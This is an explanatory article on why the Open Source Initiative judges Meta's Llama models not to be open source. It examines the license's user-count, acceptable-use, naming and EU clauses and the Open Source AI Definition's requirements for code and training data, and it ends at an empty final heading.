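# The Open Source Initiative's ruling that Meta's Llama is not open source

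## What "open source" means and what the OSI said about Llama

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. Meta, Facebook's owner, released them between February 2023 and April 2025 and called them open source from the second version on. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* (July 20, 2023) and again in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* (February 18, 2025). In October 2024, the OSI also published a separate definition for AI systems, which Llama did not meet either.

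### The parts of a language model

A trained language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion of them. Engineers write a program, called the training code, that sets these weights by running a large body of text through the model and adjusting them a little at a time to improve its predictions. That text is the training data, which for Llama 2 came to about 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of words.

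Anyone who has a trained model's weights and a fairly short program to run them can use the model on their own machines. They can also train it further for their own purposes, which engineers call fine-tuning. They can do both without the original training code or data, which they would need to find out what the model learned from or to rebuild it from scratch.

A developer can therefore publish some parts of a model and withhold others. Meta releases Llama's weights but withholds the dataset and training details, as the Linux news site It's FOSS explained in *OSI Calls Out Meta for its Misleading 'Open Source' AI Models*. A model whose weights people can download is usually called "open-weight", whatever its license.

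A developer can also release different parts of a model under different terms. With the first Llama, Meta released the code for running the model under the GPLv3, a license that the OSI approves, but reserved the weights for researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted the weights on BitTorrent, and Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted or linked to copies. People who had downloaded the weights could run the model, but they didn't have Meta's permission to use them.

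### Four freedoms and ten criteria

Open source is about permission. The idea comes from the older free software movement, which asks whether users have four freedoms: to use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it, all without asking anyone first. The movement numbers them from zero, so "freedom 0" is the freedom to use the program for any purpose. These freedoms are separate from price, since a program can cost nothing and still deny its users all four.

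The Open Source Initiative (2006) traces the phrase "open source" to a strategy session in Palo Alto, California, on February 3, 1998. Shortly before the session, the browser company Netscape had announced it would release its source code, the human-readable text of a program. Christine Peterson suggested the term. The participants wanted to promote shared development on business grounds, and they thought "free software" sounded too philosophical and political. Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the OSI later that month.

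In 1997, the volunteers who build the Debian operating system approved guidelines, drafted by Perens, for deciding what counts as free software. The OSI removed the references to Debian and published the rest as the Open Source Definition (OSD). It added the last of the ten criteria in 2004 and has otherwise changed little but the wording.

"Open source doesn't just mean access to the source code" is the first sentence of *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), and the list that follows bears it out. Only the second criterion is chiefly about what the developer hands over: the program must come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The rest are conditions on the license:

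- It must let anyone sell or give away the software as part of a larger collection (criterion 1), and must allow modified versions (3), with some room for keeping the author's original text distinct from other people's changes (4).
- It must not discriminate against any person or group (5), or restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavor (6). The OSI's own examples of such fields are business and genetic research.
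- The rights must pass to everyone who receives a copy, with no further license to sign (7), and must not depend on the program's being part of a particular product (8).
- It must not restrict other software that travels alongside (9) or depend on a particular technology (10).

The OSD lets a licensor set some conditions on how people redistribute the software. A license may require modified versions to carry a different name, and may require people who distribute a modified version to use the same license, as the GPL does. Criteria 5 and 6 rule out conditions on who may use the software or for what. The OSI says it included criterion 6 because it wanted businesses in the community and saw limits on business use as a trap. A license must meet every criterion to be open source under the OSD.

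### What the OSI can and cannot decide

"Ruling" is a loose word for what the OSI said about Llama. The OSI has no legal power over Meta, and its formal decisions are approvals of licenses. *The License Review process* (2006) describes how it makes them. Someone submits a license to a public mailing list and affirms that it meets the Open Source Definition, specifically mentioning criteria 3, 5, 6 and 9. Anyone may comment. Normally after 60 days, a committee judges whether there is a consensus and makes a recommendation, and the OSI's board votes on it. A newly written license must meet further requirements, including that other licensors can reuse it without changing the terms and that it doesn't favor its author over the people who accept it.

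The OSI published its first list of approved licenses in October 1999. Governments and standards bodies now refer to that list, and much of the organization's standing comes from it.

The OSI files its two statements about Llama, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* and its predecessor, under "official positions of the organization", a category in which only staff and board members can publish, after vetting. Each statement compares Meta's license with the published criteria, and neither cites a board vote on the license.

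How much that matters depends on who is entitled to judge whether a license meets the Open Source Definition (OSD). A 2017 column in Linux Magazine argued that only the OSI's review process can decide this, and that nobody outside it may claim that an unapproved license satisfies the OSD. On that view, Meta should not call Llama open source without the OSI's approval. But in 1999 the OSI itself advised people who saw no certification mark on a product to read the vendor's license and compare it with the definition themselves. Anyone can do the same with Llama's license, and the OSI's verdict is sound only if that comparison supports it.

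The OSI cannot stop anybody from using the words "open source." It applied for a US trademark on the phrase but let the application lapse. Its press release of June 16, 1999, kept on its site as *Open Source Certification* (2007), explained that the trademark office would almost certainly have refused because the phrase is too descriptive. Raymond, then the OSI's president, wrote, "We must rely on market pressure to protect the concept from abuse." Mitchell (2020) points out in *Open Source Property* that the OSI owns the phrase only as part of the longer marks it has registered.

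Today the Open Source Initiative claims as trademarks its name, its abbreviation, its logo and the phrase "OSI Approved Open Source License". A company that put that phrase on an unapproved license would invite a trademark claim, but calling a model open source uses none of these marks. A commenter on the OSI's forum, in the thread under *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, urged the organization to enforce its trademark by sending out letters, but the marks it claims don't cover the term "open source" on its own.

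Some of the OSI's opponents even dispute that it gave the phrase its meaning. David Heinemeier Hansson of the software company 37signals has argued that the trademark failed because the term was already widely used before the OSI tried to define it. A reply on the blog Open Path, *osi really did initiate open source*, found only scattered uses of the term before 1998. The 1999 press release also offers little support for Heinemeier Hansson's argument. It concedes that the concept had become mainstream by then, but attributes this partly to the OSI's own success in spreading it.

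The OSI's authority comes from most of the software industry agreeing to use its definition. In *Community contributions*, Maffulli (2025), its executive director at the time, reprinted his remark to the news site TechCrunch that the community and the industry have come to rely on the definitions as "objective measures". Maffulli was an interested party, but the reliance has a practical basis, which the Linux Magazine column described well. A developer who sees that a license is open source knows that the software is free to use without hiring a lawyer to read the terms. If a company applies the label to more restrictive terms, developers can no longer safely rely on it.

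### From the first Llama to the last

Meta announced the first model, then spelled LLaMA, on February 24, 2023. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, with a noncommercial license and case-by-case access for researchers. Meta presented the release as part of its commitment to "open science" and did not use the words "open source" in the announcement.

Meta first called Llama open source when it released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023. Meta (2023) introduced the model as "the next generation of our open source large language model" and said it was free for research and commercial use. Taken literally, the phrase also described the first Llama as open source, although its license prohibited all commercial use.

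The OSI answered two days later. It welcomed the wider access but objected that the license restricted commercial use for some users and banned certain purposes for everyone, contrary to criteria 5 and 6. It said Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The OSI had asked Meta to correct the description. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023) also carried a July 21 post by EleutherAI, a research group that builds and publishes language models. The post praised Llama 2's license as Meta's most permissive yet but called the open source label misinformation.

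The OSI made one hedge in its statement. It applied the OSD to Llama "even assuming" that a term made for software could validly describe a language model, which consists of several resources of different kinds. The OSD refers to source code, and it isn't obvious whether a model's source code would be the weights, which people modify when they fine-tune, or the code and data that produced them. In July 2023 the OSI was still running a series of events to settle the question, and The Decoder reported that the OSI planned to present a release candidate that October.

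The work took a year longer than that. In the meantime, Meta released Llama 3 (April 18, 2024), Llama 3.1 (July 23) and Llama 3.2 (September 25). Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) came out on October 28, 2024. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted an analyst that same day who was not surprised that Llama fell short of it. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December.

The OSI issued a second, angrier statement in February 2025. In it, the OSI found the same two failures in the Llama 3 series, along with restrictions that Meta had added since the first statement. It also endorsed an evaluation by the Free Software Foundation, the free software movement's main organization, which had rejected the Llama 3.1 license the month before, judging that it fails at freedom 0.

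Llama 4 appeared on April 5, 2025, in two models called Scout and Maverick. Meta announced a third, Behemoth, but never released it, and no further Llama followed. Both OSI statements predate Llama 4, so applying them to it means checking its license against the OSI's criteria. One commenter in the OSI's forum did this, in a post the OSI had not vetted. The commenter quoted a clause that withholds rights from people and companies based in the European Union, and concluded that Llama 4 was "still not Open Source".

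### Two tests

Coverage of the OSAID often ran these events together. The market research firm EMARKETER reported in *New industry definition of open-source AI challenges Meta’s Llama model* that Llama "no longer falls under the industry definition of open-source AI". But the OSI had no earlier definition of open source AI, and it had rejected Llama 2's license under its definition of open source software fifteen months before. The phrase "no longer" wrongly suggests that Llama had once qualified and that the OSI then changed its standard.

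In its second statement, the OSI wrote that "there is no need to bring up" the OSAID to judge whether the Llama 3 licenses give users basic freedoms. It insisted on this because the OSAID was controversial and, it complained, some critics were mixing their objections to the new definition with the argument over Llama. The record shows that the OSI objected to Llama's license in 2023, before it released the OSAID. Arguing that the OSAID is badly drafted, or that the OSI should never have written one, therefore doesn't answer the 2023 objection.

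The OSD tests the license, so a person can apply it by reading only the license text. The OSAID covers the whole system and requires the code and information about the training data in addition to the freedoms.

A model that fails on its license therefore fails both, but a company that published weights under an OSI-approved license and disclosed nothing about the training data would fail only the second. A contributor to a Debian mailing list (2024) considered the OSAID far too lax but still read its requirements as cumulative. The contributor argued that, to comply, Meta would have to change the license and list all the publicly available training data and where to obtain it, among other things. Changing the license means redrafting a legal document, while the other changes would require Meta to publish material it has kept private.

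## Testing Llama's license against the Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) cites two criteria of its definition against Llama. Under criterion 5, "The license must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." Criterion 6 rules out any license that stops people from using the software for a particular kind of work, such as running a business. Neither criterion has an exception for restrictions that affect few people or serve a good purpose.

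Meta's license lets anyone who accepts it use, copy, change and pass on the model without paying. Later terms limit that permission, and those are the terms to compare with the Open Source Definition. Meta wrote a new license for each version of Llama, so the result can differ between versions.

### The 700-million-user clause

Section 2 of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* applies to companies with more than 700 million monthly active users. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) contain the same clause, with only the version's name changed.

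The count includes the users of everything the company and its affiliates offer, whether or not it uses Llama. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives as examples the users of an internet service and the customers of a firm's software or hardware. A subsidiary with a few thousand customers is therefore over the limit if its parent company is.

The month in which users are counted is also fixed, as the calendar month before Meta released that version. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, that month is June, as Fortune (2023) noted.

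A company over the limit must ask for a separate license, "which Meta may grant to you in its sole discretion". The clause sets no deadline for Meta's answer, no criteria for its decision and no cap on what it may charge. Until Meta agrees, the company has none of the rights in the license, including the right to run the model for internal research.

Under the clause, a company that had 800 million users in June 2023 needs Meta's permission to use Llama 2. It would still need permission if its audience later shrank to 50 million, because only the June 2023 figure matters.

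A second company had 300 million users in June 2023 and has 750 million two years later. The clause does not apply to it. The license does not require a later count, so the company may keep using Llama 2 at any size if it follows the other terms. Later versions have their own dates. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, the relevant month is March. If the company had already passed 700 million by then, it would need permission to use Llama 4 but could still use Llama 2.

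The clause therefore works much like a list of companies that Meta fixed on release day. John Gruber took it as aimed at competitors, and in the headline of Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) he called the license "Open for Everyone Other Than Really Large Rivals".

Criterion 5 protects "any person or group", regardless of size or wealth, so excluding companies with 700 million users matters even though very few exist and those that do can afford to negotiate or to train their own models. Stephen O'Grady, a co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk, made the point in The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023): "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." Karen Sandler, a lawyer who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, told the same outlet that section 2 alone was enough to disqualify the license. The Open Source Initiative said it didn't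 question Meta's wish to limit competitors' use of Llama, only whether a license that does so can be called open source.

The clause also limits what small developers can do. Someone who improves Llama 2 and wants to share the result can't give an excluded company the right to use it, because that company must first get a license from Meta. Section 2 therefore also appears to break criterion 7, which rules out any need for a further license, though the OSI did not cite that criterion against Llama. Section 2's one exception is for anyone who receives Llama inside "an integrated end user product". The company with 800 million users could buy a customer-service program that runs on Llama, but the exception wouldn't let it download the model and build its own.

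### The Acceptable Use Policy

Section 1 of the license makes the Acceptable Use Policy part of the agreement. Users promise that they "will not use, or allow others to use" the model for a long list of purposes. Much of the list consists of crimes such as human trafficking and fraud, but it also includes activities that are lawful in many circumstances, including military work, the nuclear industries, work with controlled substances, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies and heavy machinery.

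These are fields of endeavor in the ordinary sense. In its FAQ, Meta gives the example of an electric company that manages Burlington's grid, which may not use Llama to help manage it. Meta adds that a registered operator of critical infrastructure may use Llama for unrelated work, so the electric company could presumably use it to answer letters about bills. Because Meta restricts an activity, not a kind of company, the policy fails criterion 6 rather than criterion 5. The OSI wrote criterion 6 with businesses in mind, but its wording covers every field.

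The bans on illegal uses are also open to objection, though they look harmless by comparison because the law already forbids those uses. The Open Source Initiative's notes on criterion 5 say that a license may remind people that export laws exist, but "it may not incorporate such restrictions itself". Llama's license does incorporate them, by making compliance with the law, including trade law, a condition of use. If a user breaks an export rule, Meta could therefore end the license and require the user to delete the model, in addition to any government penalty. This objection is weaker than the one about power grids because the notes are not formally part of the definition.

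Meta's later policies contain more restrictions. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", which Llama 2's policy did not. Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to stop it refusing requests, to learn how robust its safety training is. On a plain reading, the ban covers that work. It would then limit which modifications people may make, although criterion 3 requires a license to allow modification.

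If the policy forbids someone's intended use, Meta invites them to write in and says it will consider each case. That may help some people, but they still have to ask Meta for permission.

### Training other models, and the name "Llama"

Developers often use one language model to help train another, for instance to write practice examples or grade documents. The Llama 2 license forbade using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives. Meta's FAQ extends the ban to AI models of any kind, which is broader than the license's wording suggests. On either reading, Meta barred every user of Llama 2, regardless of size, from using it in an entire field, the building of other models. The ban clearly fails criterion 6, though neither of the OSI's statements mentions it.

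Llama 3 kept the ban, but Llama 3.1 dropped it three months later, as the lawyer Kyle Mitchell showed by marking up the two texts in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). From that version on, developers may train other models on Llama's output, but if they release such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Developers who release a product that contains Llama must also display the words "Built with Llama", include a copy of the license and, if they distribute the model itself, keep Meta's copyright notice.

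The notice and the copy of the license are ordinary conditions that many open source licenses share. The naming duty is more unusual, because criterion 4 lets a licensor require a modified version to carry a *different* name, so that users know who is responsible for it, whereas Meta requires developers to use its own brand. The duty also extends to models that contain no part of Llama, as Meta acknowledges in its FAQ. Still, none of the ten criteria clearly forbids it. Criterion 9 protects only software distributed with the licensed program. The naming and attribution duties alone are therefore not enough to conclude confidently that the license fails the definition.

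They can still be a burden. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues built a family of Japanese language models and tried to keep the training data free of restrictive terms (*LLM-jp-4*, 2026). They wanted the benefits of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Its makers had used Llama 3 to grade some 450,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small program on those grades to select pages from the rest of the web. Llama had written none of the pages, but Liu and colleagues thought that the naming duty or the 700-million-user clause might still apply to their own model if they trained it on the data.

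The researchers regraded the same pages with another model, Qwen3-32B, which has a standard Apache 2.0 license. Then they trained a new selection program and ran it over 24.5 billion documents, which took 128 high-end processors about a day and a half. They redid the work because Meta's terms might have reached that far, though they didn't establish this.

### People and companies in the European Union

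In its second statement, the Open Source Initiative complained that the newer licenses exclude "any persons in the European Union from using the model". The exclusion is narrower than that. It is in the Acceptable Use Policy and applies only to multimodal models, which work with images as well as text. Meta does not license those models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. The policy's next sentence exempts "end users of a product or service" that incorporates the models. The commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum who quoted the clause against Llama 4 left that sentence out.

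Meta's FAQ covers several cases. A company based outside the EU may build a product on a multimodal Llama model, sell it to Europeans, and have developers in its European office work on it. A developer in that office who is domiciled in the EU may not use the model for a personal project. A company based in Lyon may not build the same product, though its staff may use the foreign company's version.

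The effect of the European exclusion depends on the version of Llama. According to Meta, the exclusion is in the policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Llama 3.2 included two models that handle images, which the exclusion covered, and two smaller text-only models, which Europeans could license. Llama 3.3 handles only text, so the exclusion had no effect. Both Llama 4 models handle images, so the exclusion covers the whole release. The OSI's complaint was about the Llama 3 series, and it overstated the restriction. Its description is more accurate for Llama 4, although end users are exempt even there.

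Even with the correction, the license fails criterion 5, because Meta denies developers who live in some places rights that it gives to developers elsewhere. The criterion forbids this even if it happens with only two models.

### Whether a license should forbid harmful uses

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) rejected the Llama 3.1 license, a decision the OSI endorsed, but it applied the four freedoms rather than the OSI's ten criteria. Slashdot's *FSF* (2025) quotes its conclusion that this is "not a free software license" and its advice to avoid the license and any software released under it. The FSF objected that the license gives Meta powers that "should only be exercised through lawmaking by democratically-elected governments". It also found that the license does not address software freedom problems specific to machine learning. The two organizations share much of their philosophy,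 so their agreement is not very surprising, but the FSF's objection to private lawmaking raises the larger question of whether the criteria themselves are wrong for AI and a responsible developer ought to forbid some uses.

The case for doing so is that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, as the first Llama's leak showed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who abuses it, but once the weights are out, the license is one of the few means of control the developer has left. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed license terms of this kind as one tool among several, and acknowledged that developers could not attach them to code already under the GPLv3. The resulting licenses are known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, has one that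 forbids, among other things, using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

Many developers evidently find this persuasive. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) reads the spread of such licenses as a sign that people consider ordinary open source licenses too permissive for capable models. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 that had a license, 12.1% had use-restricting licenses, a group in which the researchers include Llama's, and 61.5% had open source licenses.

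The Open Source Initiative's main reply is that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel runs in medical devices, airplanes and rockets, and a cautious licensor might have ruled out all three. The OSI thinks Meta has already made this mistake with controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a language model might do much good. For example, a pharmacologist who studies treatments for opioid addiction works with controlled substances. Meta lists them under activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", so it is unclear whether the policy bars this research or only dangerous dealings in drugs.

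The OSI also objects to the license's requirement that users obey the law. Laws differ between countries, and some are unjust. A journalist who used Llama to prepare an article that a dictatorship had banned would also violate Meta's license.

*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It proposes licenses that would let developers impose restrictions after release, "based on circumstances as they unfold". Developers could then respond to harms they had not foreseen. But anyone who built a business on such a model would have to worry that a later restriction might forbid it.

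The restrictions may also be hard to enforce. Meta says it cannot see what people put into a downloaded Llama or what comes out, and it relies on others to report violations. McDuff and colleagues favor use restrictions, yet they describe the tools for detecting breaches as "severely lacking". According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. Liu and colleagues add that people who mean to misuse a model may ignore its license, while conscientious users have to work out whether a vague prohibition covers them. A ban can still deter an established company, which would not want to lose its license or be sued, but it is much less likely to deter an anonymous fraudster, the kind of user that supporters of these licenses worry about most.

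The FSF has since hardened its position, calling RAILs unethical as well as nonfree in an April 2026 post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It argued that the licenses deny people programs they could use for the common good and still let developers exercise power over users.

On the evidence so far, the restrictions burden careful users more reliably than they stop dangerous ones. Someone who weighs the risks differently could still prefer BLOOM's license to an open source one, but they would be choosing a different kind of license. McDuff and colleagues make the same distinction, calling it "obvious" that use restrictions contradict the four freedoms.

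The safety argument also doesn't justify the 700-million-user clause, which excludes companies because of their size, however carefully they would use the model. In its FAQ, Meta answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" by describing "a bespoke commercial license" with protections against misuse. But even if Meta withdrew its Acceptable Use Policy, the license would still fail criterion 5 because of the clause.

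## Testing the model against the Open Source AI Definition

Llama would fail the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) even under a license that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approves, because Meta withholds information about the model's code and training data.

### Why a license was not enough

The Open Source Initiative says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that when it took up the subject, nobody had a clear answer about what counts as source code in an AI system. An engineer can learn very little about why a model behaves as it does by reading its weights.

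OpenAI released the code and weights of its speech-recognition model Whisper under the MIT license, which the OSI approves, so anyone may change and share them. But OpenAI did not release the training data or the code that prepared it, an omission Sam complained about in *The Missing Third Leg* on the OSI's forum. Users are allowed to investigate how Whisper learned its mistakes, but they lack most of the material they would need.

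The OSD never required anyone to publish a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, so a company might argue that it shouldn't have to publish training code either. The OSI responds that compilers are standardized, unlike training code. A programmer who lacks one compiler can generally use another, but no standard tool lets anyone reconstruct a model's training.

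### What the definition requires

In version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative keeps the four freedoms and makes access to the following a precondition for exercising them:

- The parameters, such as the weights, under terms that the OSI approves.
- The complete source code used to train and run the system, under OSI-approved licenses. This includes any code for filtering the data and the settings used in training.
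- "Data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", also under OSI-approved terms.

The OSI used the word "terms" for the weights because it is unsettled whether copyright covers them. The requirements are the same if a company calls only its "model" or its "weights" open source, so Meta couldn't satisfy the OSI by applying the label only to Llama's weights.

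Suppose a hospital trains a model on Wikipedia, a news archive it bought and its own patients' records. To meet the data information requirement, it must list Wikipedia and where to obtain it. It must also identify the archive and its seller, even though the next user will have to pay for a copy. It may keep the patients' records private, but it must describe where they came from and how its staff selected, labeled and processed them, so that another hospital could assemble a similar dataset from its own patients.

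The OSI's FAQ is stricter about training data than its definition. In the FAQ, the OSI writes that developers must share any training data that others may legally copy and reshare. The definition requires only a list of the publicly available data and where to obtain it, so a developer who read it literally could comply without sharing any data. The OSI also doesn't specify how close a rebuilt system must be to the original to count as "substantially equivalent".

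### What Meta withholds

Meta publishes Llama's weights, but they do not meet the definition because the license excludes some users and some uses. Llama also fails the code requirement because Meta has published code for running the models, but not the complete code it used to filter the data and train the models.

Meta said it trained Llama 2 on publicly available data but did not list the sources. A skilled person who wanted to build an equivalent model wouldn't know which websites or books to collect, or in what proportions. Copyright may prevent Meta from distributing the material, but a list would satisfy the definition. Disclosure still carries a legal risk. The OSI says the dataset behind EleutherAI's Pythia model faces a legal challenge in the United States.

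### How the OSI made the definition

According to the Open Source Initiative's final report on the process, the organization's board set a deadline of October 2024 and two conditions for the definition. Developers, users and people affected by AI had to support it, and it had to come with examples of existing systems that met it. The second condition limited how strict the definition could be, since it ruled out any requirement that no existing system met.

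In February 2024, the OSI set up four working groups, each studying one system: Llama 2, Pythia, BLOOM and the computer-vision library OpenCV. Members voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share a system. Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 group worked for Meta. The other groups also included people connected with the systems they studied.

The votes put the weights, the model's architecture and the code for training and running it under "required", the code for preparing data under "likely required", and the training datasets under "maybe required". The OSI says it drew the line between the last two categories "arbitrarily", to test whether a definition that left out the datasets would let in systems that were clearly not open source. It named Llama as an example of such a system.

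The OSI therefore expected Llama to fail before anyone had tested it, so Llama 2's failure is weak evidence that the OSAID correctly separates open source AI from other AI. Checking a draft definition against cases that seem clear is still a reasonable way to write one, and the OSI had already said in 2023 that Llama's license was not open source.

### The trial on 13 systems

Volunteers then reviewed 13 systems whose makers described them as open, doing most of the work in May 2024. They used drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, several versions before the final text. The OSI reported these results:

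| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would pass with a different license | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Lacked required components | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

BLOOM and Llama 2 both have licenses that forbid certain uses. BLOOM could meet the Open Source AI Definition if its makers changed the license, because they had already published everything else the definition requires. Meta would have to change its license and release more material. The OSI did not list the components that Llama 2 lacked.

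The results are less solid than the table suggests. Most of the volunteers couldn't finish their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documents. LLM360 certified its own models. The OSI gave no result for three of the 13 systems (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking), and StarCoder2 is not on its list of systems reviewed. Four people reviewed Llama 2, including the two Meta employees from the working group. No one reviewed Llama 3 or any later version for the OSI, so readers have to apply the definition to those versions themselves.

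A reviewer can show that a system fails the definition by pointing to one missing component or forbidden use, but must find every required component and check its terms to show that it passes. A reviewer who can't find the training code also can't easily tell whether the developer withheld it or put it somewhere obscure. The OSI concluded that certifying a system would require its developer's cooperation.

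The OSI has decided to assess only legal documents, as it does for software, and calls the 2024 results "not certifications of any kind." The think tank Open Future welcomed the definition but argued in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* that compliance has to cover individual systems as well as licenses. If no one checks the systems, a company that discloses a good deal about its data could declare itself compliant, and outsiders would have to argue over whether it had disclosed enough.

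### Whether anyone can study a model without its data

Many of the definition's critics think the OSI asked for too little. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, arguing that training data is a neural network's source code and that the OSI lets developers keep it secret. "Secret" is too strong, because even developers with unshareable data must describe it in full and disclose its provenance, though they can withhold the data itself.

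Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who sat in the Llama 2 group, explained on the OSI's forum why researchers need the original training data. To find out whether a change to the training code improves a model, they train it with and without the change on the same data. If they have to use different data, they can't tell whether the change or the data made the difference. Zhou also worried that nobody else could rebuild the model if the original company closed.

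In April 2025 Zhou took the argument to the Debian project. The proposal, Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), would have kept models released without their original training data out of the main Debian archive, even if their license was acceptable. Eight developers seconded it, but Zhou withdrew it.

The OSI's defense is mostly legal. Maffulli argued in All Things Open's *For the good of us all* that European law lets developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them, so a duty to publish datasets could force them to break the law. Patients may agree to let a medical model train on their records without agreeing to have those records published. The OSI added in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) that large datasets inevitably contain some copyrighted material by accident, and that a model should not lose its open source status when someone discovers it. The OSI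 expects that requiring all the data would shrink open source AI to a tiny niche.

These are good reasons why a developer might be unable to release data, but they do not show that other people can study the model equally well without it. The OSI concedes that training data is "important for studying" these systems. The OSI's argument about modification is stronger, since engineers routinely fine-tune models without the original data. The OSAID therefore gives up some of the freedom to study so that more systems can qualify. How much it gains from this is debatable. In the same 2025 report, the OSI praised OLMo as a model trained entirely on open datasets, so at least one such model exists.

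In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024), a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, is less certain than Schneier about the remedy. Kühn considers freely licensed public data the ideal but doesn't know whether anything less necessarily violates users' rights, and expects the answer to take at least a decade. Kühn mainly objects that the OSI published a definition too early, under pressure to find systems that already met it, when it should have issued recommendations.

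None of this criticism helps Meta's case, because a definition that required the datasets would exclude Llama for one more reason, and withdrawing the OSAID would not change the verdict on Llama's license.

The one objection that might help Meta is that the OSAID is too restrictive. A presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organizations' open source offices, included this complaint, on the grounds that people have made thousands of derivatives of Llama with new capabilities without its training code or data-processing code. This is true, and it shows how much people can do with weights alone, but they are adapting a finished model. They can't remove a source from Llama's training data and train the model again, which the OSI thinks people should be able to do with an open source system. Even if the OSI dropped the code requirement, Meta's restrictions on use would remain.

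### The disputed vote

Sam also attacked the vote behind the decision on data. In the OSI's thread *We heard you*, OSI staff counted 20 votes for requiring training datasets, while Sam counted 28. The difference came from the Llama 2 group, the only one whose members could vote "-1" against a component. When the OSI added up all four groups, those votes canceled support from members of other groups. According to Sam, one of the two Meta employees voted against requiring data every time.

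The OSI admitted the mistake and apologized in *We heard you*, where Nick wrote on behalf of the staff that the negative votes should have counted as zero and that "Sam's analysis is correct". Yet the OSI states in its final report that it removed the negative votes, recounted and got the same results.

Both statements can be true. The OSI classed a component as "maybe required" if its vote total fell between the average for all components and one and a half times that average. Removing the negative votes raises the average, so it raises the cutoffs too. In Sam's totals, the average is a little under 20, so the "maybe" range runs to about 29, and training datasets stay inside it with 28.

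The cutoff affected the result more than the miscount did. When Sam sorted the same totals into two groups with a standard statistical method, training datasets fell among the components to require. In both counts, most of the votes for requiring data were for the freedom to study (13 of 20 in the OSI's count and 15 of 28 in Sam's). A member of the Llama 2 group who had voted to require data replied that voting was a poor way to settle a technical question. The member thought leaving the data out was a political decision that the OSI was entitled to make.

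If the flawed count had any effect, it was to make the definition more lenient toward companies like Meta, and Llama 2 failed anyway.

### A threshold or a scale

Other critics object to using a single cutoff for open source AI. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro, in *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, that the OSI should describe a spectrum instead of taking a "one size fits all" approach. On the OSI's forum, several people preferred two labels, one for models released with their data and one for models released without it.

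Mozilla, which endorsed the OSAID in 2024, has since promoted a scale of openness. Its *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026, summarizes a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts. The framework describes how open a system's data, code, weights and documentation each are, without prescribing a correct level for every system. Llama would do fairly well on weights and badly on training data, which is more informative than a ruling that it is not open source.

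Maffulli replied in the 2025 report that open source is a threshold. The operating systems Linux and BSD have different licenses, but both are open source. Lawmakers also need a threshold, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open source systems from certain duties and somebody has to decide which ones qualify. A scale can coexist with a threshold, just as an exam can have both marks and a pass mark. Meta could fairly cite a scale to show that Llama is more open than a model that people can use only through a company's servers, but a developer still wouldn't know from this whether the license permits a particular product.

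Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK and once sat on the OSI's board, would define the components of an AI system separately rather than define open source AI as a whole. In The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Brock compared AI to "cloud" and "mobile", product categories that nobody needed to define in this way. A year later, she told the news site FOSS Force that existing definitions should cover code and data, with perhaps a new one for models. Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition, told the same site that the OSAID had not stopped companies from misusing the term, and has written a post applying the original definition to AI. Both approaches avoid the argument over data information, but Llama's license would still be a problem under either.

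### Plans to revise the definition

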